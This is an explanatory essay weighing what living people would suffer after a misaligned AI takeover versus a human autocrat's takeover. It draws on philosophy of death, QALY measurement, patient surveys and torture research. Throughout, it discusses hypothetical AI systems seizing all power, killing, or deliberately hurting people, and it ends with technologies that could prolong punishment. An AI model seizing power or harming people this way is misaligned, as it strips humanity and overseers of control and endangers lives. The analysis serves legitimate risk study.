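# Fates worse than death for living people under a misaligned AI or a human autocrat

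## What is being compared, and for whom

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems seize control of the world and leave humans with little or no power over it. Researchers also discuss a human version, in which one person or a small group seizes that control with the help of obedient AI. People alive at the time might die in either event. Survivors would live under a power they did not choose and probably could not remove, and for some of them survival might be worse than death.

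Writing on these risks has focused much more on how many people would die than on what would happen to the survivors. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think it overwhelmingly more likely that a superhuman AI would kill everyone than keep anyone alive. They treat survival as a niche scenario in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, part of the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Ryan Greenblatt finds that view implausible in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* and guesses that about half of living people would die. But he too focuses on the fraction who die, and mentions fates worse than death only in passing, chiefly in a footnote. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out when existing people should want superintelligence to arrive, using a model in which failure immediately kills everyone.

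Human takeover has received less attention. Davidson (2025) compares the two in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* and leans towards thinking human takeover would be worse. He judges them mostly by the winner's moral character and how well the winner would use the "cosmic endowment", the resources of the reachable universe. He says humans are more likely than AIs to act out of sadism or revenge, but he does not estimate how many living people would suffer as a result.

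Suppose two takeovers each kill half the population. The survivors of the first live in peace, while a tenth of the survivors of the second are tortured for the rest of their lives. The two takeovers are equally bad if we count only deaths.

### The two takeovers

Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, describes AI takeover as AI systems actively seizing power and thereby disempowering humanity. He defines power roughly as things, such as money or control of a widely useful technology, that help many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of goals. He distinguishes AI takeover from a group of humans using AI systems to seize power for themselves.

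Greenblatt defines a misaligned AI takeover more strictly. The AI systems must go egregiously against their developer's intentions, no other group of humans may control them, and they must end up with effectively all the power of Earth's civilisation. Power they acquired from humans through deals they largely kept does not count.

In a human takeover, one person or a small group uses AI that obeys them to seize effectively all power. Davidson studies what he calls AI-enabled human coups, a wider class of events that includes the seizure of a single country. Seizing one country is not a human takeover, because the ruler doesn't control the rest of the world. "Autocrat" refers both to whoever is in control after a human takeover and to the head of an existing dictatorship, because real dictatorships are the closest thing to evidence about how someone would behave after a takeover.

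A human takeover and a misaligned AI takeover differ in who ends up giving the orders. If a faction steals a company's AI model and uses it against the company, the result is a human takeover because the faction controls the model, even though the model is acting against its developer's intentions. If the model later stops obeying the faction and removes it from power, that is a second takeover, this time by a misaligned AI.

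Bales distinguishes several losses people can suffer when others gain power. Domination is an illegitimate ability to get someone to do what they otherwise would not. Incapacitation is the loss of a person's ability to build a good day-to-day life, with food, shelter, company and some meaning. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of all influence over the shape of civilisation. A misaligned AI might do all of this. An autocrat could also dominate and incapacitate everyone else, and they too would have no say in the shape of civilisation. But on Bales's definition this would not disenfranchise humanity, because even a single dictator's whims are a form of human influence.

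Losing power is also different from having a terrible life. Bales describes a possible future in which humans keep most of Earth's resources and a flourishing society, while AI systems run the rest of the galaxy. Humanity would be largely disenfranchised, but nobody would have to be miserable. He mostly leaves open how bad each kind of disempowerment would be, noting only that a cruel dictator losing control is different from a democracy losing it. Getting from "humans have lost control" to "some humans would be better off dead" therefore requires a further argument about what the new ruler wants from people, or would do to them by accident.

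Humans might also lose their influence without anyone seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states have served people fairly well partly because they needed human labour and thought. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens want than one funded by taxes on their work. This dependence weakens as AI replaces people in one role after another, even if no AI plots against them and AI abilities never jump suddenly. In the milder version, which the paper calls relative disempowerment, people may stay rich while their share of economic influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, for instance because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

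This slow process could ruin a great many lives, but it has no moment when someone seizes power, and there may be no ruler whose cruelty or indifference could be assessed. It is relevant to the choice between an AI and an autocrat only if it ends with one of them in control.

### Living people and everyone who might ever live

How bad a takeover is depends on whose interests count. On a person-affecting view, an outcome's effects on particular people make it better or worse. In *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley traces these views to two claims that many people find intuitive: one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone, and existing cannot be better for a person than not existing. These views typically imply that, other things equal, people are never required to create extra people, however happy those extra people would be.

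Philosophers differ over who belongs among the particular people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* gives a broad form of the underlying intuition, on which an act can be wrong only if it makes things worse for some existing or future person. The comparison of takeovers uses a narrower form, which counts only people alive when the takeover happens. Children born afterwards and digital minds that the new rulers might create do not count in their own right. A living parent's anguish over a child born later does count, because it is part of the parent's own life.

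The alternative is what Bostrom calls an impersonal perspective, which considers all possible future generations, including people whose existence depends on present actions. He notes that most earlier work on the trade-offs of advanced AI took this perspective, in which human extinction is a very large concern because it would prevent so many future lives.

An invented example shows how much the two can differ. It uses the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which is a year of life multiplied by a weight for its quality, where 1 is full health, 0 is as bad as death, and a negative weight is worse than death. Suppose that a misaligned AI kills all eight billion living people instantly and painlessly, and that nothing of value follows. Suppose instead that an autocrat takes over and every living person has 20 more years at a weight of −0.5. The regime then collapses, and 100 billion people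 born later enjoy 50 QALYs each.

| | AI kills everyone | Autocrat rules, then recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Each living person | 0 | −10 QALYs |
| All living people | 0 | −80 billion QALYs |
| People born later | 0 | +5,000 billion QALYs |
| Everyone together | 0 | +4,920 billion QALYs |

The sudden end is better for every person alive at the start, but the autocrat's rule is better by an enormous margin if we count everyone who will ever live. The figures are illustrative and are not predictions about either kind of ruler. The example puts all living people below zero to avoid the separate dispute over how to weigh one living person's loss against another's gain.

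The narrow view has a well-known fault as a complete theory of ethics. If merely possible people do not count, then their misery does not count either, so the view struggles to explain why it would be wrong to bring miserable beings into existence, as the Center for Reducing Suffering points out. Jan Narveson, Johann Frick and others have argued that a person-affecting view can be amended to object to creating misery without implying a duty to create happiness. Whether or not they succeed, the narrow view, which Bostrom treats as one perspective among several, is still useful for considering what a takeover would mean for oneself and the people one knows, which many readers would want to know first.

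Someone who refuses to compare existence with non-existence can still call some lives worse than death, because the refusal concerns only people who never exist. A person who dies in a takeover has already lived, so the comparison is between a life that ends then and a longer version of the same life. A person-affecting view can make that comparison without difficulty.

### One person's fate, extinction and s-risks

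A fate worse than death is a future that is worse for the person living it than dying at its start would be. The dividing line is the zero point, the level of wellbeing at which continued life is neither better nor worse for someone than death. Theories of wellbeing differ on where that point is.

*Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) uses a grid to sort bad outcomes by how many people they affect and how severe they are. The grid separates harm to one person from harm to the whole species, which are easy to confuse.

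| | Endurable | Terminal | Hellish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Human extinction | A global hellscape |
| Personal | A stolen car | Death | Extended torture followed by death |

A single prisoner whom a ruler tortures for years and then kills belongs in the bottom right-hand corner. That person has suffered a fate worse than death, but humanity has not gone extinct and no s-risk has come true.

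An s-risk (suffering risk) is a risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, which Sotala and Gloor describe as "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far". Even the lifelong torture of everyone now alive might not qualify, given how many humans and animals have already lived and suffered, although Sotala and Gloor describe hellish conditions that affect everyone as the worst kind of s-risk. The astronomical numbers come mainly from minds that do not exist yet. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that a single star could support 10<sup>25</sup> minds, or more than a million billion for each person alive today. If a small fraction of such a population lived in agony, an s-risk would have occurred even if everyone alive today had died peacefully of old age.

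Extinction ends suffering along with everything else, but much suffering may come before it. A ruler could torment people for decades and then wipe them out.

Much of the thinking about extreme suffering and AI comes from people worried about s-risks. Their explanations of why a powerful agent might cause suffering can often apply to living people, but their numerical estimates cannot, because a scenario that fills the galaxy with suffering digital minds may involve no living humans.

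### Three quantities

How the takeovers compare for living people depends on how many of them survive, what share of them suffer a fate worse than death, and how bad that fate is and how long it lasts. Each of these quantities is conditional on the takeover having happened. How likely the takeover is is a separate matter.

Whether someone counts as having survived depends on how death is defined. Redwood Research includes any modification without informed consent that the victim would consider about as bad as death or worse, or that turns the victim into an extremely different person. It also includes scanning someone's brain and running it on a computer, if the person would object on reflection. This definition is reasonable for counting lives lost, but it groups victims who are still conscious and in misery, the people of most interest here, with those who feel nothing. A person whom the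 new ruler holds for ten terrible years and then kills would also be counted as a death in the final tally, despite having suffered a fate worse than death.

The incidence of a fate is the share of all living people who suffer it. The total includes people who die in the takeover. If half of eight billion people survive and one survivor in fifty suffers the fate, 80 million people suffer it, an incidence of 1%.

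The total harm is the number of people affected multiplied by severity and duration. If those 80 million people each live 40 years at a weight of −0.5, the total is 1.6 billion QALYs below zero. Eight million people in the same condition for 400 years give the same total. An ordinary human lifespan limits duration, so anything that lets a ruler prolong life, or prolong it selectively, could matter as much as a tenfold change in incidence.

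The three quantities also depend on one another. An AI with no interest in people might kill all of them within a week, in which case hardly anyone would suffer for long. A ruler who wants people alive will kill fewer of them, which is better for the living if the ruler cares about them to some degree. But if the ruler wants subjects to punish or hostages to threaten, the same low death toll could come with a high incidence of fates worse than death.

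## When a life is worse than death

A life can be worse than death only if dying can be better for someone than living on. This is hard to make sense of, since the person who dies is no longer there to be better off. Most philosophers who accept the idea explain it in terms of what death takes away.

### Death as a loss

Nagel (1970), in *Death*, argued that if death is bad, it is bad only because the dead person loses the good things in life. Philosophers call this the deprivation account. Keats, who died at 25, lost more than Tolstoy, who died at 82, because Keats could have had many more years. According to *Death's Distinctive Harm*, philosophers now generally agree that the deprivation account explains what kind of harm death is, although they still argue about who suffers the harm and when.

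The same reasoning explains how death can be good for someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) sets out a common version, on which an event is good or bad for us to the extent that it makes our lifetime welfare higher or lower than it otherwise would have been. Dying now removes the value of the rest of a person's life from their lifetime total, so death is a loss if that value is positive and a gain if it is negative. The person is at the zero point when that value is zero.

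Medical ethics already allows for negative values of R. Fiester's *Surrogate Wars* cites the bioethicists Beauchamp and Childress, who hold that suffering and loss of cognitive capacity can be so severe that death is in a patient's best interests.

R depends on what would have happened if the person had not died, which is sometimes unclear. McMahan (1988), in *Death and the Value of Life*, discusses people who would have died anyway from another cause. Suppose a ruler's police shoot a woman who would have died of an infection the next day. The shooting shortened her life by one day, but it seems odd to call her death a tiny misfortune. The definition of a fate worse than death mostly avoids this problem because it sets a fixed comparison between the future a person actually has and dying at the start of it.

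The Greek philosopher Epicurus argued that death cannot be good or bad for the person who dies, because everything good or bad for us consists in sensation and the dead have none. He added that we are never present for our own death, since we no longer exist once it arrives. If he is right, death cannot harm people or benefit them by ending their misery.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a patient under anaesthetic. Being unconscious during surgery is good for him because it prevents pain, even if it gives him no pleasure. If preventing pain is enough to make something good for a person, then death can be good for someone who would otherwise suffer.

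An Epicurean can object that the patient, unlike the dead person, wakes up. Cyr replies in *How Does Death Harm the Deceased?* that some harms seem not to need a living victim. Suppose everyone comes to believe, after an author's death, that her brother wrote her books. This seems bad for her, even though she will never know. A committed Epicurean will deny it, and Cyr admits that such cases are unlikely to change either side's mind. Broome (2008) argues in *What is your life worth?* that Epicurus misread his own theory. He agrees that there is no time at which death harms you, but says it may still harm you. A shorter life normally contains less pleasure than a longer one, and someone who cares only about pleasure should count that as a loss.

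If Epicurus was right that a painless death does not harm the person who dies, the fate of survivors would be more important. A takeover could then harm living people only while they were still alive, including through painful deaths. But this would also mean that an AI that painlessly killed all eight billion people in their sleep would harm none of them, which few people can believe. The deprivation account better explains why both mass killing and lasting misery are terrible.

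### Bad years and bad lives

Because R covers the rest of someone's life, a terrible period does not by itself make a future worse than death. Suppose an autocrat imprisons a man for five years at a weight of −1, and he then lives for 30 years at 0.7. His future is worth −5 + 21 = 16 QALYs, so it is better for him to survive. If the autocrat never releases him and the weight stays at −1, the same 35 years are worth −35 QALYs, which is worse than death.

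A good life can also end in a fate worse than death. A woman who lives for 40 years at a quality weight of 0.9 and then 20 years at −0.5 has a lifetime total of 26 QALYs. Her life was good as a whole, yet she would have been 10 QALYs better off if she had died at 40. Conversely, someone whose life has been miserable so far is better off living if their future will be pleasant. Whether a takeover is worse than death for someone therefore depends only on the years after it.

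Whether a life is worse than death can also depend on when the comparison starts. If a misaligned AI left people alone for 20 good years and then mistreated them for five, someone who counted all 25 years might judge that surviving the takeover was worthwhile. The last five years could still be a fate worse than death, because dying at the end of the twentieth year would have been better.

These sums are valid only if good years can make up for bad ones. Sotala and Gloor describe a common intuition that no amount of happiness can make up for suffering as severe as torture. If that is true within one life, the released prisoner might have been better off dead, however well the next 30 years went. Torture survivors' accounts are evidence about whether that is plausible.

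### Where theories of wellbeing put the zero point

The value of someone's remaining years also depends on what makes a life go well. Hedonists think only pleasure and pain matter. On desire-based theories, a person's life goes well when they get what they want. On objective-list theories, some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. A discussion on Practical Ethics, an Oxford blog, suggests examples such as deep relationships, worthwhile achievements, developing one's talents and experiencing beautiful things.

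Nagel describes a case in which these theories imply different answers. An intelligent man suffers a brain injury that leaves him with the mind of a contented infant. He has no worries, and a custodian satisfies his few remaining desires. Is this man's life worse than death?

A hedonist should say that the injured man's life is clearly better than death, since he has many pleasures and little pain. A desire theorist has to decide which desires count. The man now gets nearly everything he wants. But before the injury he may have wanted to finish a book or raise his children, and he may have wanted very strongly never to live like this. If those earlier desires still count and were strong enough, his life could be worse than death on this view.

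On an objective-list theory, he has lost nearly everything on the list except pleasure. But losing good things can only bring a life down towards zero. For his life to fall below zero, the list must also include things that are bad for people in themselves, such as degradation or complete dependence on someone else, and these must outweigh his pleasures. Two people who accept the same list of goods could therefore disagree about whether he would be better off dead.

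Nagel himself says the severity of the man's misfortune "approaches that of death", which makes it nearly as bad as death but not worse. Nagel also sets the zero point lower than a simple hedonist would. He thinks experience is good in itself, so life can be worth living even when the bad things in it outweigh the good ones. He does not extend this to mere biological survival. He says almost everyone would be indifferent between dying now and spending 20 years in a coma before dying.

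The theories disagree much less about severe and lasting pain. It feels terrible, its victims desperately want it to stop, and it makes friendship and achievement very difficult. They disagree most about people who are comfortable but have lost most of their abilities or freedom. If a ruler left a billion people like the man in Nagel's example, a hedonist might count no fates worse than death and a desire theorist might count a billion.

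### Putting numbers on it

Health researchers often value states of health with a method called the time trade-off. An interviewer describes a state and asks someone to choose between living in it for ten years and living for fewer years in full health, with death at the end of either. The interviewer changes the number of healthy years until the person finds the two options equally good. If six healthy years are as good as ten years in the state, the state's value is 6 ÷ 10, or 0.6.

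*Health values of hospitalized patients 80 years or older* used the time trade-off to measure how 414 patients valued their current health. On average, they considered a year in their current state as good as 9.7 months in excellent health, which gives a value of 0.81.

This question no longer works if someone would rather die immediately than spend ten years in the state, because they would prefer even zero years of healthy life. Older interviews then switched to a choice between dying now and spending *t* years in the bad state followed by full health for the rest of the ten years. If the person finds the two options equally good, the healthy years exactly make up for the bad ones. If *V* is the value of each year in the state, then *tV* + (10 − *t*) = 0, so *V* = −(10 − *t*)/*t*.

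| Years in the bad state | Healthy years afterwards | Raw value | Rescaled value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 8 | −4 | −0.8 |
| 0.25 | 9.75 | −39 | −0.975 |

Full health is worth only 1, so a single raw answer of −39 can cancel out 39 people who gave the highest possible value. Researchers therefore often rescaled negative answers to keep them above −1, for example by dividing *V* by 1 − *V*, as in the last column. But a rescaled value can't be read as the number of healthy years that would make up for a bad one. Someone who answers −4 wants four healthy years for each bad year, while the rescaled value of −0.8, read the same way, would mean less than one.

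In newer interviews, people instead imagine ten years in full health followed by ten years in the bad state, and say how many years in full health alone would be equally good. If the answer is *x* years, the value is (*x* − 10)/10. This puts good and bad states on the same scale, but the lowest possible value is −1. Anyone who would give up all ten healthy years to avoid the bad state gets this value, even if they would have given up 50.

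These choices matter a great deal for the worst outcomes of a takeover. If a person's answer gives a state a value of −4 on the raw scale, 40 years in that state come to −160 QALYs. The same answer gives −32 QALYs on the rescaled version. Values designed to stop at −1 are likely to understate how bad the worst states are.

The best-known negative values come from the EQ-5D, a questionnaire about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Its newer version has five levels for each, which makes 3,125 possible states. Researchers assign a value to every state, and some are negative.

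The number of states that fall below zero depends on whom researchers ask and what they tell those people. In *Does context matter?*, people in three countries valued these states first without context and then in a scenario with three months left to live and limited support.

| | States worse than death, no context | States worse than death, three months to live with limited support |
|---|---|---|
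| Australia | 15.5% | 32.5% |
| United Kingdom | 12.2% | 24.6% |
| Ireland | 5.3% | 14.7% |

These are percentages of possible states, not of patients. The share at least doubled in each country when people imagined a short life with little support. So a value measured without context, or with good care in mind, may be too high for someone a new ruler has abandoned.

### What patients expect and what they report

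Emily Rubin, Anna Buehler and Scott Halpern asked patients more directly about states worse than death. Between July 2015 and March 2016, they interviewed 180 people aged 60 or older who had serious illnesses, such as advanced cancer and heart failure, at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania. The patients rated ten conditions on a five-point scale from "worse than death" to "much better than death". Live Science's *What's Worse Than Death?* gives the main results.

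| Condition | Patients' ratings |
|---|---|
| Bowel and bladder incontinence; relying on a breathing machine | More than half said worse than death |
| Being unable to get out of bed; constant confusion; relying on a feeding tube; needing care all the time | More than half said worse than death or the same |
| Living in a nursing home | More than half said better than death |
| Being at home all day; constant moderate pain | More than three-quarters said better than death |
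| Using a wheelchair | Less than 5% said worse than death |

The patients seem to have feared dependence and loss of control more than moderate pain. If healthy people do too, many of them might say that life under a hostile ruler, even without torture, would be worse than death.

In *What Do Hospitalized Patients Say Would Be Worse Than Death?*, written for CHIBE, a research centre at the same university, Rubin gives several good reasons not to take these answers literally. Most of the patients were not in the conditions they rated. People are often bad at predicting how they would feel, and they tend to focus on what would change and forget what would stay the same. Some patients may have imagined incontinence as an isolated problem, and others as part of a general decline.

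People may also prefer death for reasons other than their own wellbeing. Essel, Akweongo and colleagues (2025), in *It Is Better For Me To Die Than To Be Disgraced*, interviewed 28 people in Ghana about states worse than death. One reason they gave for preferring to die was the burden on their families. Similarly, someone might rather die than let a ruler use them as a hostage, even if life as a hostage would be bearable for them. Others may not mean "worse than death" literally, as *Should We Provide Life-Sustaining Treatments to Patients with Permanent Loss of Cognitive Capacities?* points out.

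People in such conditions often describe their lives more positively. Locked-in syndrome, for example, leaves people conscious but almost completely paralysed and unable to speak, and many communicate by moving their eyes or blinking. Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues (2011), in *A survey on self-assessed well-being in a cohort of chronic locked-in syndrome*, sent a questionnaire to 168 members of a French patients' association and analysed 65 of the 91 replies. The patients rated their wellbeing from −5, the worst period of their lives, to +5, the best period before they became locked in. Forty-seven of the 65 (72%) gave a rating of zero or higher, which the researchers counted as happy, and their median rating was +3. The other 18 had a median of −4.

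The survey may overstate how many patients are happy. The patients whom the researchers excluded for incomplete answers reported more pain than the others, and patients in the worst condition may not have replied at all. If everyone missing from the analysis was unhappy, only 47 of the 168 people invited, or 28%, were happy. Patients also needed help to answer, which may have made it harder for them to complain.

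Zero on this scale is halfway between the best and worst times of someone's life, so it is not the zero point either. A person slightly below it might still much prefer living to dying. Only four of the 59 patients who answered the question about euthanasia wanted it, but 58%, including about half of the happy patients, did not want doctors to resuscitate them if their hearts stopped. Bruno and colleagues admit that this makes it hard to tell what those patients meant by happiness.

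Patients who had been locked in for longer were happier. This could be because people adapt, or because unhappy patients die sooner and drop out of the sample. Following the same people over time helps to separate the two explanations. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* describes a study that surveyed 39 locked-in patients in both 2007 and 2013. Nearly 75% reported that their quality of life had stayed the same or improved. But the first survey had 67 patients, and the result could still be too favorable if the 28 missing from the second were worse off.

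*Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome* (Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama, 2023) reviewed 13 studies and found that patients mostly reported reasonable wellbeing. Carers and medical staff tended to rate patients' psychological quality of life lower than the patients did. Yet the studies also found that between 27% and 68% of patients had thought about suicide or euthanasia. Outsiders can also miss suffering. In the *French Survey on Pain Perception and Management in Patients with Locked-In Syndrome*, 49% of 51 patients reported pain, and most of those had not told clinical staff.

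On balance, this is good evidence that many people adapt to conditions healthy people regard as unbearable, but also evidence that a substantial minority don't.

### Whose judgement should count

Suppose a woman says today that she would rather die than spend her life in prison. Ten years into her sentence, she says that her life is worth living. Which judgement should we believe?

The later judgement has an advantage, because she now knows what prison is like. Bruno and colleagues use similar reasoning to question health values that come from panels of healthy people. People in a bad state can also confirm that death would be better. Sotala and Gloor point out that some seriously ill people choose euthanasia where the law allows it, which suggests that healthy people are not simply mistaken when they judge some illnesses to be worse than death.

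The reason to trust the earlier judgement is that hardship can lower people's standards. According to the discussion on Practical Ethics, people can adapt to terrible circumstances and so go on leading very bad lives. One reader objected that this is circular, since it assumes a life can be very bad even if the person living it is content. If a locked-in patient enjoys her family's company and says she is happy, the objection seems right. The objection is weaker when a ruler has shaped what people want, or punishes them for complaining.

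People's right to decide in advance whether to go on living is a separate matter from how many of them would be better off dead. The same blog argues that a patient can validly refuse life-saving treatment even if she knows she would later be happy, just as Jehovah's Witnesses can refuse blood transfusions. That may be correct, but it does not show that her later life would be bad for her.

The difference could be very large after a takeover. In a hypothetical case, 400 million survivors live in permanent confinement, with enough food and no torture. If 60% would have said beforehand that this was worse than death, but only 10% still say so after several years, then 240 million people have fates worse than death by the first standard and 40 million by the second. Surveys of healthy people could therefore greatly exaggerate the number of such fates.

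People may not adapt this well in all circumstances. Most of the locked-in patients in the French survey lived at home and had a partner, and those with less anxiety and some recovery of speech tended to be happier. People under a neglectful ruler might still have enough company and routine to adapt, but a cruel ruler could isolate them, keep them afraid and make their treatment worse whenever they began to cope.

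The later judgement is therefore the better guide when people have had time to adapt, their minds are intact and they can speak freely. Many survivors of a takeover might not meet those conditions. A prisoner who tells her guards that she is content gives very little evidence that her life is better than death. Her pain, her fear and what she valued before her capture would be better evidence.

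## Torture and suffering prolonged by technology

Torture is the most obvious candidate for a fate worse than death, but the law defines it by who causes the pain and why, as well as by how severe the pain is.

### What counts as torture

Article 1 of the United Nations' *Convention against Torture and Other Cruel, Inhuman or Degrading Treatment or Punishment* defines torture. CTI's *UN Convention Against Torture*, a guide for governments considering joining, divides the definition into four elements. The victim must experience severe physical or mental pain or suffering. Someone must inflict it intentionally. They must have a purpose, such as obtaining a confession or punishing or intimidating someone, or a reason based on discrimination. Finally, a public official, or another person acting in an official capacity, must inflict, instigate, consent to, or acquiesce in the pain or suffering.

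Three invented cases show how the definition applies after a takeover.

| | An autocrat's guards hurt a prisoner to get a confession | An AI's factories poison the people who live nearby | An AI hurts people to frighten others, with no state behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe pain or suffering | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intent | Yes | No | Yes |
| Purpose | Yes | No | Yes |
| Involvement of an official | Yes | No | Probably not |

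Only the autocrat's guards clearly commit torture. Even they might have an excuse, because the full definition of torture, which the African Court reproduces, excludes pain that arises only from lawful sanctions. An autocrat, who writes the laws, could try to pass the treatment off as lawful punishment.

The AI that hurts people on purpose fails only the last test. If it governs the world, a lawyer might argue that it acts in an official capacity, but the Convention refers to a "person" acting in that capacity. The World Medical Association's broader definition focuses on the perpetrator's coercive intent and does not require a link to a government, according to *Treatments and interventions addressing chronic somatic pain in torture survivors*. That definition would probably cover this AI, but not the one that poisons people by accident.

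People near the factories may be in as much pain as the prisoner. Severity is the only one of the four elements that measures how bad the experience is, and the definition leaves out its duration. The other elements matter to victims mainly because they affect what happens next. A torturer has a reason to keep victims from moving away, but an AI that hurts people by accident does not. An interrogator may stop after a confession, but a ruler who wants to punish someone forever has no reason to. An official's involvement usually means the victim has nobody to appeal to, which would be true of almost everyone after a takeover.

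A count of fates worse than death should include severe suffering, whatever its cause. It still helps to reserve the word "torture" for suffering that a human or an AI inflicts deliberately, because such suffering is harder to escape.

### What happens to survivors

Torture is common enough that researchers have studied many survivors. *Reported Methods, Distributions, and Frequencies of Torture Globally* (Milewski, Weinstein et al., 2023) reviewed 266 studies and found reports of torture in 105 countries.

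*Association of torture and other potentially traumatic events with mental health outcomes* (Steel, Chey and colleagues, 2009) is a meta-analysis of 181 surveys of 81,866 refugees and other people affected by conflict, from 40 countries. Overall, 30.6% of people had post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and 30.8% had depression. The rates varied between surveys, from 0% to 99% for PTSD, partly because the surveys used different methods. After adjusting for these differences, reported torture was the factor most strongly associated with PTSD, with roughly double the odds (an odds ratio of 2.01, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.52 to 2.65). The odds ratio for depression was 1.48. Because these figures come from comparing surveys of different populations, they can't fully separate the effects of torture from those of war and exile.

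Newer reviews have found similar or higher rates of PTSD but are less informative about torture. *Prevalence of mental disorders in refugees and asylum seekers* gives a rate of 31%, based on 36 studies. Sisenop, Chatarajupalli and colleagues (2025), in *Human rights violations are associated with forcibly displaced population's mental health*, reviewed 55 studies of 31,573 displaced people and found a rate of 39.6%. But they measured human rights violations with an index of how peaceful each country is, which cannot show how torture survivors differ from other refugees.

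PTSD is also only a rough guide to whether someone's life is worth living. Quality of life is a closer one, and *Iranian and Iraqi torture survivors in Finland and Sweden* (Garoff, Tinghög and colleagues, 2021) measured it in population samples of 545 men, 162 of whom reported torture.

| Share of men with poor quality of life | Finland | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Torture survivors | 40.7% | 36.3% |
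| Survivors of other traumatic events only | 21.2% | 20.8% |
| No traumatic events | 10.4% | 6.0% |

In Finland, 36% of torture survivors also felt lonely frequently or always, compared with 9% of men who had been through no traumatic events. The true figures may be worse, because fewer than half of the men invited took part and mental health problems are more common among people who don't respond. But about 60% of the torture survivors did not have a poor quality of life on these measures, and many people with a poor quality of life would still much rather live than die.

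Most studies in this field survey people only once, according to *The Mental Health Costs of Armed Conflicts*. *Long-term trajectories of PTSD or resilience in former East German political prisoners* (2013) instead draws on interviews with the former prisoners in 1995 and again 14 years later. It classed 36% as having chronic PTSD, 26% as recovered, 27% as resilient and 11% as having delayed-onset PTSD.

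Treatment seems to help torture survivors only a little. *Psychological, social, and welfare interventions for torture survivors* (Hamid, Patel and Williams, 2019) combined 15 trials with 1,373 participants. By the end of treatment, therapy had reduced PTSD symptoms by the equivalent of a fall from 2.49 to 2.37 on a four-point scale, but the trials did not show that the improvement lasted. *Systematic review of factors associated with quality of life of asylum seekers* describes a study of 45 refugees at a Danish rehabilitation centre for torture victims. Their physical, mental and social quality of life had not changed significantly after 9 or 23 months.

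Torture often does lasting harm that doctors can't undo, but most people who escape it and reach safety probably have lives that are better than death. That counts against the idea that torture always makes the rest of someone's life not worth living. It doesn't show that later good years make up for the torture, because these studies measured only how survivors were doing afterwards.

### Torture without release

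These findings are a poor guide to what would happen to someone a ruler never released. The people studied had survived, and most had got away. Prisoners who had died or were still being held could not take part, and they may have had the worst experiences.

The studies also measure the effects that remain after torture has stopped, and having nightmares about prison is very different from still being there. Steel and colleagues found that PTSD and depression became less common as time passed since the conflict. Among the East German prisoners, opportunities to talk about their experiences afterwards helped to predict how they fared. Someone who is never released has no time afterwards in which to recover.

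One bias runs in the opposite direction, because some of the refugees' unhappiness may have little to do with what happened in prison. They have lost their homes and must adjust to a new country, and more than half of the men in both the Finnish and Swedish samples were out of work, whether or not they had survived torture. But this bias seems small next to the difference between past torture and continuing torture, which only death is certain to end when a prisoner has no hope of release.

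### Technologies that could postpone the end

In her blog post *Enhanced punishment* (2013), the philosopher Rebecca Roache considered how technology could make prison sentences longer. She wrote it after a British court sentenced a couple to life in prison, with a minimum of 30 years, for murdering a four-year-old boy. She called this punishment "laughably inadequate" compared with what they had done to him.

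One of her suggestions was life extension, which could make a life sentence last several hundred years if medicine could stop people from ageing. Nobody would have to develop the treatment for this purpose. Anders Sandberg, who was working with Roache on a paper about punishment, commented that if everyone gained access to life extension, existing sentences would become more severe than judges had intended. Another commenter thought prisoners would be unlikely to receive a scarce treatment. Scarcity might similarly limit an autocrat to prolonging the lives of a few hated enemies, but a cheap treatment would largely remove that limit.

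Roache also discussed mind uploading, or brain emulation. This would involve scanning a brain in great detail and running a computer model that works in the same way. A fast enough computer could run the model much faster than a biological brain. At a million times normal speed, 1,000 years of experience would take less than nine hours. A prisoner kept alive by life extension might be freed when the regime collapsed, but a regime that lasted only a day could inflict centuries of suffering on an emulation.

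Drugs that alter a person's sense of time would be a weaker way to prolong suffering. Roache notes that time already seems to pass more slowly for people who take psychoactive drugs or feel afraid. But it is unclear how much more a person would suffer in a day that only feels longer.

Forced resuscitation could be used to keep a prisoner from dying of injuries or illness. Doctors can already restart some stopped hearts and use breathing machines and feeding tubes to keep very ill people alive. A ruler could order them to use these methods on someone who had refused treatment. But the methods don't stop ageing, and they can't bring back someone whose brain has died.

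As of October 2026, no treatment can keep people alive for centuries, and nobody has emulated a human brain. When Roache wrote her post, the anti-ageing researcher Aubrey de Grey believed that the first person to live to 1,000 had already been born. Nobody can yet know whether he was right, but the longest well-documented human life is still 122 years. A ruler with far more capable AI might make faster progress, so today's limits are weak evidence of what would be possible decades after a takeover.

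### Whether a longer sentence is a worse one

Many readers thought Roache was recommending these punishments. In *The future of punishment* (2014) she said she endorsed none of them and that it was important to assess technologies ethically before anyone developed them. The New Atlantis was unconvinced and accused her of presenting a detailed case for the punishments as mere discussion. Roache accepted that her original post had been unusually emotional.

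David Wallace, one of her critics, commented that anyone who wants to make prisoners suffer more can already do so with very old methods. An autocrat therefore wouldn't need advanced technology to make a prisoner's life worse than death. The new technologies matter mainly because they could make such a life last longer.

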